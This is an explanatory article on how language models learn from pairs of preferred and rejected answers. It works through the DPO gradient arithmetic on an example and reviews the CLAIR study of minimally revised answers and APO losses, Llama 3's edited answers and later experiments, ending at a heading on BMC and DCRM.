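# What models learn from minimally edited versions of their own outputs

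## How a model learns from a pair of answers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then train it further, on far less data, to follow instructions and answer in the way people want. This later stage is called post-training, and much of it uses comparisons. For each prompt, the developers have two answers and a judgment of which is better, and they adjust the network to favour the better one. The better answer is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer.

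Whoever builds the dataset chooses where the two answers come from. One method is to have a model answer the same prompt twice and let a judge pick the better answer, which gives an independent pair. Another is to take an answer the model got wrong and change only what is wrong with it, which gives an edited pair. The two answers in an edited pair may differ by one word. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of pair teaches more, but part of what each kind can teach follows from the arithmetic of training, which is short enough to go through in full.

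### Probability, one token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The program draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

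$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the network's weights, the numbers that training changes. $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the text so far as a state, the next token as an action, and the model as a policy for choosing actions.

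The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens. Even if a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per token. Each term depends on all the text before its token, and this causes most of the difference between edited and independent pairs.

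### Imitating one answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no pair. It takes a target answer and raises its probability by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. Its gradient gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and training moves the weights a small step the other way. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive that this step pushes the target token's logit up by one minus the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets a push of 0.7. Every other token's logit goes down in proportion to that token's probability.

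SFT on a corrected answer trains the model on every word, including those it had right, though the training has the strongest effect on the words to which the model gave the lowest probability. SFT usually comes before any training on comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the stage that establishes instruction-following for later stages to build on.

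### Direct preference optimization

Learning from comparisons used to take two steps. Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one step is enough. Its method, DPO, starts from the same goal of getting as much reward as possible while staying close to a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, gives the distance between the two models, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that distance.

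This goal has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Turn the equation round and it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it. It happens not to matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption about how people choose, the probability that they prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ drops out of the difference. The loss for one pair is then

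$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=G(y_w)-G(y_l),\qquad G(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

with $y_w$ the chosen answer (the "winner"), $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. $G(y)$ is what an answer has gained in log-probability over the reference model, and the margin $\Delta$ measures how much more the chosen answer has gained than the rejected one. The gradient is

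$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

One term in the brackets pushes the policy towards the chosen answer, and the other pushes it away from the rejected answer. The factor in front sets the strength of both pushes. It is large when the policy has moved the wrong way on a pair and approaches zero as the margin grows. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that the policy and the reference model are identical before the first update, so $\Delta$ is zero and $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.5. This holds for every pair, regardless of who wrote the answers.

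Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the brackets contain one term for every token of both answers. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the same factor multiplies every term. The preference judgment applies to the whole answer, and nothing in the formula identifies which words led to it.

### Four ways to build a pair

DPO works the same way wherever its pairs come from. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues described four ways of constructing pairs and built a dataset with each. In the table, "the model" means the one to be trained.

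| Construction | Where the two answers come from | What settles the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The model's own answer, and a reviser's edit of it | The edit is always the chosen answer |
| Judge, own answers | Two samples from the model | A judge |
| Judge, others' answers | One answer from each of two other models | A judge |
| Stronger model | The model's own answer, and a fresh answer from a stronger model | The stronger model's answer is always the chosen one |

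Only the revision method produces a pair in which one answer is an edited version of the other. The reviser can be a person or another model; D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to revise answers from the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A revised answer might therefore make a good training target just because a better model helped write it. The stronger-model construction controls for this by having the better model write its own answer instead of editing the weaker model's.

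The standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues samples both answers from the reference model and asks people to judge them, though they note that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset than collect a new one. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, sort common datasets by whether both answers come from the same source and whether the label comes from a judge or from a fixed ranking of the sources. Their scheme has no separate category for edited answers. An edit can also make an answer worse. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, train models to extract structured records from text. They start with a correct record, add a plausible error, and use the edited version as the rejected answer.

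### One wrong number

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give an example pair from their data. The prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as "only 2 out of 5 restaurants" in one line and 3 out of 5 in the next. GPT-4-turbo corrected the count in its revision, but it also changed a good deal more, because its instructions covered clarity and engagement as well as correctness.

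Suppose the two answers differ only in the count. The rejected answer is "In the table, 2 of the 5 restaurants are in Paris", and the chosen answer has "3" in place of "2". Suppose also that each word, number and comma is one token, and that after "In the table," the model gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over all other tokens.

The opening words cancel out of the gradient. The term for "In" appears twice, with a plus sign from the chosen answer and a minus sign from the rejected one. Both terms are for the same token after the same prompt under the same weights, so they are equal and cancel exactly. The same happens with "the", "table" and the comma. Fodeh and colleagues state the general rule that everything before the first differing token cancels. They conclude that if the model was weak on some of those shared words, DPO gives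 it no direct help with them. SFT on the corrected sentence would have trained the model on those words directly.

Then comes the edited position. The context is still identical, but the tokens differ. For any token $v$, with $c$ standing for the prompt plus "In the table,", the softmax derivative that Huang and colleagues use gives

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(\text{“3”}\mid c)}{\partial z_v}=\mathbb{1}[v=\text{“3”}]-\pi(v\mid c)$$

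where $z_v$ is the logit of $v$ and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formula for "2" has the same $\pi(v\mid c)$ at the end. Subtract one from the other and the probabilities vanish:

$$\mathbb{1}[v=\text{“3”}]-\mathbb{1}[v=\text{“2”}]$$

That is plus one for "3", minus one for "2", and zero for the rest of the vocabulary. SFT on the corrected answer does something similar at this position but less sharply:

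| Token | Probability before | Push on its logit from SFT | Push on its logit from the edited pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 0.3 | +0.7 | +1 |
| "2" | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |
| All others together | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The entries in the DPO column still have to be multiplied by the common factor. With $\beta=0.1$, a usual setting, this factor starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the learning rate scales the update down further. After enough steps to raise the logit for "3" by 0.5 and lower the logit for "2" by 0.5, the probabilities are roughly 0.52 for "3" and 0.38 for "2", so the model now favours the right count.

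This calculation assumes that the logits can change independently. In a real network, the same weights produce the logits at every position, so an update meant to change one word's logit can also change others. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this result that is a little closer to practice. They freeze everything but the network's last layer, use single-token answers, and assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over some set of candidates. Under these conditions, a DPO step always raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected token's.

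SFT's push on "3" shrinks as the model gives it more probability, falling to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. With the edited pair, the probabilities cancel, so the push stays at one and only the common factor, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, can reduce it. That factor is slow to shrink. With $\beta=0.1$, it is still about 0.27 at a margin of 10, when the ratio of the two probabilities has grown about 22,000-fold. Huang and colleagues argue that this unbounded pressure is one reason models state falsehoods with near-certainty, but the effect they measured from DPO alone is modest. After one pass over 3,000 ordinary preference pairs, near-certain errors on 22,267 factual questions rose from 1,615 to 1,641.

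Both answers contain the words "of the 5 restaurants are in Paris", but these words follow a 3 in the chosen answer and a 2 in the rejected one. Because the contexts differ, the gradients differ, and subtracting them leaves a remainder. The remainder may well be small at each word, since a model predicts "of" about as confidently after either number, but it is not zero, and Yuan and colleagues show that it can lower the chosen answer's probability.

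### When the answers share nothing but the prompt

Suppose the model answers a second time and writes, "Three restaurants on the list are Parisian: Le Jules Verne, Chez L'Ami Jean and La Tour D'Argent." A judge prefers this to the sentence with the wrong count. The two answers differ from the first token, so the clean plus-one, minus-one push applies to "Three" and "In" and teaches the model how to begin a sentence. After that, no token in one answer shares a context with any token in the other, so nothing cancels exactly. The update raises the probability of every token of the chosen answer in its context, including the colon and the restaurant names, and lowers the probability of every token of the rejected answer, including "restaurants are in Paris", which was fine.

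That sum includes the correction along with everything else. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which words made an answer better or worse and changing the probability of those words. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difficulty to spurious differences, which have no bearing on the preference. *GAW-PO* (2026) raises the same problem for the rejected answer alone, where standard DPO penalises every token equally, whether or not it contributed to the rejection.

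Edited pairs are not always better than independent ones. Over thousands of independent pairs, an opening like "In the table" will appear in winning answers about as often as in losing ones, so the pushes toward and away from it will roughly cancel. The model still learns whatever tends to accompany winning, which includes accuracy but also length or a chatty tone if the judge favors them. Some of the extra differences are also worth learning. Naming the three restaurants lets a reader check the count, and an editor told to fix only the error would never have added the names.

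An edited pair does not eliminate the credit problem, because tokens after the first difference still contribute to the update, even when they don't affect whether the answer is correct. In the two datasets that Fodeh and colleagues use, the tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up about 20% and 13% of the text. The rest is text such as brackets and field names.

Huang and Goyal measure edit size, the amount of text that differs within a pair, in two ways. The first is the token-level edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other. The second is the gap between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two answers. An edit that is small by the first measure can be large by the second. The restaurant edit has a distance of 1, and the edited position contributes log(0.6/0.3), about 0.7, to the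 gap. If the model had given "3" a probability of only 0.0001, the distance would still be 1, but that contribution would be 8.7.

Small edits may also have a drawback. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who work on models that describe images, argue in *P²-DPO* that when both answers rest on nearly the same visual evidence, their gradients on the vision-related weights largely cancel, so the model learns little about how to look at an image. They acknowledge that their argument is partly heuristic, and the edited position in the restaurant example does get a full-strength push. The logit arithmetic can't show whether that push travels back to the part of the network that misread the table (or the picture).

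The remaining issue is distribution shift, the gap between the text a model trains on and the text it produces in use. The restaurant correction seems to do well here, because the model reached "In the table," by itself, so it will probably do so again, and it would already write "3" at that point three times in ten. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between whether a model reaches a given stretch of text and whether it then gives a good next token enough probability. Editing the model's own answer ensures that the model can reach the text up to the first changed word, but not the text after it. For example, GPT-4-turbo's actual revision goes on to praise Paris as a "culinary capital", which Llama may or may not write. With a stronger model's fresh answer, this assurance covers only the prompt.

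### Two senses of "on-policy"

Researchers discuss distribution shift mostly in terms of on-policy and off-policy data, and they use the words in two ways. The strict sense comes from reinforcement learning. For Zhao and colleagues, learning is on-policy when the training text is sampled from the model's current policy, and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else, including earlier versions of the same model. By this standard, even a pair of the model's own answers becomes off-policy once training has changed the weights. A slightly relaxed version is common. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), for example, also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from a little earlier in training) as on-policy.

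In the loose sense, an answer is on-policy if the model gives it a high enough probability, whoever wrote it. Yang and colleagues mention the strict definition, but then call an answer on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>\epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$, on the grounds that fine-tuning does not change a model's sampling probabilities much. Zhang and colleagues adopt this definition. Under it, a developer can turn somebody else's answer into on-policy data by first fine-tuning the model on it, which would make no sense under the strict definition. The loose definition also has a practical weakness. An answer's probability shrinks with every token, so a long answer that the model wrote can fall below the threshold while a short answer from another source exceeds it.

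The two senses usually agree. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tested this on 2,000 prompts and found that every starting model gave its own samples a higher probability than answers from an existing dataset. The two senses differ for edited answers. The sentence with "3 of the 5" is off-policy in the strict sense, because an editor put the 3 there. In the loose sense it is almost fully on-policy, because if the later words are equally likely after either number, the model would have produced the edited sentence unaided half as often as it produced the mistake.

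## Revised answers against judged answers on the same prompts (CLAIR)

In August 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published the most direct comparison of edited and independent pairs. They assembled all four kinds of pair from the same prompts, trained the same model on each kind, and scored the trained models on the same questions. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were 32,000 requests from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. GPT-4-turbo served as reviser, judge and stronger model. They call the dataset with GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers Stronger Preferred, and they took the judged pairs of other models' answers from UltraFeedback.

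The revision method is called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Its prompt tells GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher, "minimally improve a student's answer" and copy every part that needs no correction. The judge's prompt names the same three qualities as the reviser's (clarity, correctness and engagement), and both prompts ask for reasoning first. Both datasets therefore depend on GPT-4-turbo's opinion of what makes a good answer, but the model revises the answer for one dataset and only chooses the better answer for the other.

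D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded replies that broke the required format. They also discarded revisions that changed an answer's length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4-turbo misinterpreted its instructions. That left about 32,000 judged pairs of Llama's own answers and 29,000 pairs in each of the other datasets.

### How minimal the revisions were

They measured similarity within pairs in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the percentage of all distinct tokens in the pair that appear in both answers. Levenshtein distance is the edit distance between the answers, counted in characters.

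| Dataset | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| Llama's own answers, judged | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Stronger model's fresh answers | 24.35 | 1,607 |

The third row's edit distance looks low for such dissimilar answers because the answers in that dataset are shorter.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that CLAIR wins "by a wide margin". That is fair for the comparison with GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers, but hard to accept for the comparison with two samples from Llama. If both answers in a pair had 150 distinct tokens, CLAIR's Jaccard score of 43 would mean that they shared about 90 of them, and the Llama pairs' score of 39 would mean about 84. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so it doesn't reflect whether a revision keeps whole sentences intact. Edit distance does, but it is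 only 12% lower for CLAIR.

The revisions are also fairly large in absolute terms. The average change is 1,108 characters, or about 180 words, while correcting "2 of the 5 restaurants" to "3 of the 5" changes one character. CLAIR therefore tests fairly heavy revision by a stronger model, and its results may not carry over to one-word corrections.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

The same work introduced a new family of training losses, and the results for revised answers depend heavily on which loss one uses.

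DPO's margin can grow in three ways: the chosen answer gains probability while the rejected one loses it, both gain but the chosen one gains more, or both lose but the rejected one loses more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that these outcomes can produce very different models. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones deserve 6, and the model already writes answers that deserve 9. Making the chosen answers more probable will then make the model worse, even though every label is right. This is a realistic worry for UltraFeedback, because models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, wrote about 80% of its winning answers.

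Their remedy, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), specifies which way each answer's own probability should move. Write $r_w=\beta G(y_w)$ and $r_l=\beta G(y_l)$ for the gains of the chosen and rejected answers over the reference model, scaled by $\beta$, so that $r_w-r_l=\beta\Delta$. The two main variants are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

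APO-zero rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely than it was before training and the rejected answer less likely. APO-down reduces the probability of both answers, but reduces it more for the rejected one.

Differentiating the losses shows how they do this. Let $\delta(u)=\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, the slope of $\sigma$, which peaks at 0.25 when $u=0$ and fades towards zero on either side. A training step adds some multiple of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and some multiple of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ to the weights. Apart from a common factor of $\beta$ and the learning rate, the multiples are:

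| Loss | Push on the chosen answer | Push on the rejected answer | At the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | $-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| APO-zero | $\delta(r_w)$ | $-\delta(r_l)$ | +0.25 and −0.25 |
| APO-down | $\delta(\beta\Delta)-\delta(r_w)$ | $-\delta(\beta\Delta)$ | 0 and −0.25 |

DPO and APO-zero start in the same direction and differ only in later steps. APO-down starts by lowering only the rejected answer's probability. Once a margin has opened, $\delta(\beta\Delta)$ falls below $\delta(r_w)$, the first entry turns negative, and the chosen answer's probability starts to fall too. If the two probabilities could move independently, the chosen answer would keep falling about half as far as the rejected one, because the slopes $\delta(\beta\Delta)$ and $\delta(r_w)$ are equal when $r_l=2r_w$.

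APO-zero also differs from DPO in how it treats text that the two answers share. Under DPO, the upward and downward pushes on the words before the first edit cancel throughout training, but under APO-zero they cancel only at the start. If, after some training, $r_w=0.5$ and $r_l=-2$, the upward push is 0.235 and the downward push is 0.105, which leaves a net upward push of 0.13 on every shared opening word. If those words have been losing probability as a side effect of other updates, APO-zero pulls them back up, whereas DPO does nothing about them directly. This should matter most for edited pairs, which share the most text.

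The right APO variant depends on whether the chosen answers are better than what the model writes. If they are, the model should produce more answers like them, so APO-zero fits. If they are worse, APO-down lets the model learn from the comparison without imitating the chosen answer. The experiment also included SFT on the chosen answers alone and KTO-pair, a paired version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. KTO-pair resembles APO-zero, but its threshold between gain and loss changes with the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

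### Scores on questions with known answers

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of 988 difficult questions from 16 older benchmarks. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether a model's reply agrees with the known answer. Llama scored 41.45% before training, and GPT-4-turbo scored 17 points higher. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 passes over each dataset and scored it after every pass. Each entry below gives the change in score at the best checkpoint, with the average change over all 18 in brackets.

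| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | KTO-pair | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 0.55 (−1.68) | 7.65 (2.93) | −1.05 (−5.22) | 2.15 (0.79) | 0.95 (−1.63) |
| Llama's own answers, judged | 4.00 (0.56) | 4.65 (0.02) | 3.65 (1.60) | 2.45 (−0.51) | 0.65 (−0.91) |
| Other models' answers, judged | 1.10 (−0.74) | 0.80 (−1.99) | 2.70 (0.64) | −1.00 (−2.89) | −1.95 (−1.63) |
| Stronger model's fresh answers | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −6.50 (−12.51) | −1.20 (−5.21) | 2.45 (0.49) |

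These figures come from the journal version of April 2025. An early version by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gave the same SFT figures for CLAIR as for Llama's judged answers, 0.65 and −0.91, which the journal version corrects. The journal version still has an error in the SFT entry for other models' answers, where the average is higher than the maximum. Neither error affects the main comparison.

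With APO-zero, the model gained 7.65 points from training on revisions, enough to close 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, and 4.65 points from training on judged samples. With DPO, the usual method, it gained almost nothing from revisions and 4.00 points from judged samples. A developer who replaced judged pairs with revised ones but kept using DPO would have concluded that revision doesn't work.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues base their explanation on 100 held-out pairs per dataset, for which they tracked the probabilities of both answers. Early in training, DPO behaved like APO-zero, as the first-step arithmetic predicts. Later it resembled APO-down, and the chosen answers lost probability. This loss hurts more with CLAIR because its chosen answers are often much better than Llama's own, while the winner of two Llama samples is only slightly better than average. Their training was also long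 (Huang and Goyal, for example, stopped DPO after two passes), and a shorter run would leave less time for the later phase. Even where training widened the margin as intended, the original answers in the CLAIR pairs remained more probable than their revisions because they were so much more probable at the start.

The best of 18 checkpoint scores overstates a model's performance, because scores fluctuate and the highest one partly reflects luck. The effect is about the same for both datasets. With APO-zero, the best checkpoint beats the run's average by 4.7 points for revisions and 4.6 for judged samples, so revisions lead by about 3 points on both best and average scores. That lead equals about 30 of the 988 questions. The sampling error on a single score is about 1.6 points, and each entry in the table comes from one training run.

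A second set of MixEval-Hard questions, from August 2024 rather than June, gives some idea of how stable the results are. On these questions, the large reversal under DPO disappears. Revisions gained 5.05 points at their best checkpoint and judged samples gained 5.20, with almost equal averages. Under APO-zero, revisions still led, by 5.95 to 5.35 at the best checkpoint and by 4.39 to 2.19 on average. The fairest comparison is probably between the averages under the loss that suits each dataset best, APO-zero for revisions and APO-down for judged samples. Revisions then lead by 1.33 points on both sets of questions, which is a small advantage but a more believable estimate than the 3 points between the headline numbers.

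The rule for choosing between APO variants holds in the first three rows of the table. APO-down was best for other models' answers, most of which were worse than Llama's, and APO-zero was best for revisions. The rule holds less well for fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo. These are presumably better than Llama's, so APO-zero should have helped, but it lowered the score. On the August questions, its best change was −4.85, compared with +1.65 for APO-down. Evidently, APO-zero doesn't always help when the chosen answers are better than the model's.

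The gains were also uneven across subjects. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions that supplies 267 of the 988 questions in the June set, the best CLAIR model raised Llama's score from 34.3% to 49.2%, while the best model trained on judged samples reached 42.4%. TriviaQA accounts for about 4 points of the CLAIR model's 7.65-point overall gain. On DROP, which tests reading with some arithmetic, training on judged samples did better, at 64.3% against 58.7%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the CLAIR model fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The training more likely changed how Llama answers than taught it that much trivia, since the 29,000 revised answers were to general requests. Perhaps it made Llama commit to answers it had only partly learned, but the scores can't confirm either explanation.

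Judged samples won instead on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares two replies without an answer key. Its length-controlled score tries to correct for the judge's bias toward long replies. On that score, judged samples gained 7.63 points with APO-down, while the largest gain from revisions was 5.08, with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues put more weight on MixEval-Hard because it has known answers and was practical to run on every checkpoint, whereas they ran AlpacaEval on only two checkpoints per run. They also doubt the length correction, which has little data to work from when nearly all of a model's replies are longer than the baseline's. A simpler explanation for the judged samples' higher score may be that AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to pick the better of two replies, and GPT-4-turbo did nearly the same task when it labelled the judged dataset.

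### Whether contrast explains the gain

Stronger Preferred controls for the reviser's skill. If GPT-4-turbo's skill were enough to explain CLAIR's gain, these pairs should have worked about as well as revisions, but they lowered Llama's score under all four losses that compare answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that a major cause of CLAIR's gain is contrast, by which they mean that the two answers differ in few, mostly relevant respects.

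The SFT results support this conclusion more strongly than the paper claims. SFT ignores the rejected answer, so it tests only how useful the chosen answers are to imitate. Fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo did better there than its revisions did, with a best gain of 2.45 points against 0.95 on the June questions and 5.05 against 2.70 on the August ones. Since the revisions still worked better when contrasted with Llama's own answers, something about the pairing must have helped. However, SFT on revisions also made Llama's AlpacaEval replies 6,108 characters longer on average, so the model had probably picked up a fault unrelated to the quality of the revisions.

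APO-zero's loss is the sum of one term for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer, so the two can also be treated as separate examples. In an appendix, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried this by splitting every pair in two. The total loss over the dataset is the same apart from a constant, but an answer and its revision no longer have to enter the same update, so the words they share no longer cancel there. With CLAIR, the best gain on the June questions fell from 7.65 to 1.40 points. With judged samples, which have little to cancel, it fell only from 4.65 to 4.35. This is what one would expect if much of CLAIR's gain came from comparing the two answers side by side. However, KTO showed the opposite pattern. Its standard version, which also takes answers one at a time, did better on CLAIR than the paired version, with a best gain of 3.75 points against 2.15. The two results disagree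 and each comes from single runs, so they are weak evidence.

Stronger Preferred is hard to interpret as a control because it changes two things at once. A fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo is less similar to the rejected answer than a revision is, and it is also further from anything Llama would write, since a revision keeps stretches of Llama's own text. Either difference could explain the damage. Llama may learn irrelevant contrasts of style from pairs of fresh and original answers, or training on them may push it towards text that it can't produce well and away from text that it can. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that revisions and fresh answers both have low probability under Llama, compared with Llama's own samples. This weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because either a few improbable words or a great many can make an answer's total probability low.

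Two changes to the experiment would help separate the explanations. Llama could revise its own answers, which would keep the similarity and remove the stronger model. Or experimenters could sample many answers from Llama and pair a good one with the bad one that most resembles it, so that both were strictly on-policy and the pairs differed only in how alike they were. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest a third experiment, in which the reviser produces several versions of the dataset, each more heavily revised than the last. They note that heavier revision can add more quality and that nobody knows how much revision is best.

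### Edited answers in Llama 3

Meta was using edited answers at the same time for a different purpose. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its annotators compared answers from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one. They could then improve the preferred answer by editing it directly or telling a model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

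CLAIR revises an answer and uses the original as the rejected one. Meta's annotators instead edited an answer that had already won, which added an even better answer and widened the range of quality. Meta also trained only on comparisons where the annotators had called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", and discarded samples whose answers were similar. This filter tends to remove pairs that differ only by a small edit. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also interpret Meta's process as an effort to increase differences in quality, not to create minimal contrasts.

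Meta ran into two of the problems that the arithmetic of DPO predicts. It added an SFT term on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep their probability from falling. APO-zero addresses the same problem differently. Meta also removed special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, from the DPO loss. With those tokens included, its models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that the loss was pushing the probability of the same tokens up and down at once. These pushes do not cancel, because the text before an end marker differs between the two answers.

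### What later experiments changed

CLAIR's results are from 2024 and come from one small model and one reviser, but standard tools now support the method. According to Argilla's *Contrastive Learning From AI Revisions (CLAIR)*, developers can create CLAIR pairs with distilabel, a library for producing training data, and train on them with the APO losses in TRL, a library for post-training.

Huang and Goyal partly reproduced the poor result for Stronger Preferred. They trained two Llama models with DPO on pairs in which Gemma-2-9B's response was always labelled better than the weaker Mistral-7B's. Six of the eight benchmark scores fell below the starting model's, which they noted resembled the earlier finding. They then kept the same texts but used a reward model to choose the winner of each pair. Llama-3.2-1B started at 14.15 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and scored 10.31 after training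 with the fixed labels and 20.01 with the reward model's labels. Because the texts were the same, neither their distance from the policy nor the difference between them can explain the gap. The damage in this experiment therefore came from labels that always favoured one source, whose style the model copied, including its frequent emojis.

This suggests another explanation for the Stronger Preferred result, which is that Llama may have learned quirks of GPT-4-turbo's style. GPT-4-turbo's answer won every time in that dataset, so any such quirk predicted the winner perfectly. The same could happen with CLAIR, since the revision always wins, but a reviser that copies much of the original has less room to show its own style. A fifth dataset, in which a judge compared the two models' answers and sometimes preferred Llama's, would have been useful.

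*What Matters in Data for DPO?* challenges the emphasis on contrast more directly, though by contrast it means a large gap in quality within a pair, where D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mean a small and relevant difference in text. Its experiments recombined answers scored by a reward model into new pairs. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while widening the gap with the chosen answers held constant added only 0.8 to 1.4. On this evidence, CLAIR may have beaten judged samples largely because a GPT-4-turbo revision is a better answer than the winner of two attempts by Llama. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers should then have done well too. The recombined pairs also consisted of independent answers, so the results don't show what happens when quality stays the same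 and only the amount of shared text changes.

The same work proves that DPO approximates SFT on the chosen answers when those answers are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy. This is mainly because a model's probabilities sum to one, so the gradients from the rejected answers average to zero over the model's own samples, leaving only the gradients from the chosen ones. After training on UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and continued SFT scored 35.8.

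The proof assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent, which an answer and its revision are not. But the averaging argument still holds for edited pairs at the very first step. In the restaurant sentence, Llama writes "2" with probability 0.6 and "3" with probability 0.3. If a reviser changes every wrong number to "3", then six times out of ten the pair pushes "3" up by one and "2" down by one. Three times out of ten the number is already right, so the pair has no effect. In the remaining case, the pair pushes "3" up and some other token down. The average push is +0.7 on "3" and −0.6 on "2", the same as SFT on the corrected sentence, so the rejected answer adds nothing on average at the first step. It does remove noise, because the pushes on the copied words before the correction cancel within each pair, while SFT has to average them out over many examples.

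The equivalence ends once training moves the policy away from the model that wrote the rejected answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sampled those answers once and trained on them for 18 passes, and by the end their DPO and SFT results differed widely. On Stronger Preferred, SFT gained 2.45 points at its best checkpoint and DPO lost 5.00.

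## Making independent answers more alike, by rewriting and by selection (BMC and DCRM)

CLAIR starts from the model's own answers and does not use any comparisons a developer already has. Most existing preference datasets pair answers that were written independently, and two methods try to improve these datasets by making the answers in each pair more alike. BMC (Bridging and Modeling Correlations) rewrites one of the answers. DCRM is a score that helps a developer choose which two of several answers to pair, without changing their text.

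### Rewriting the rejected answer

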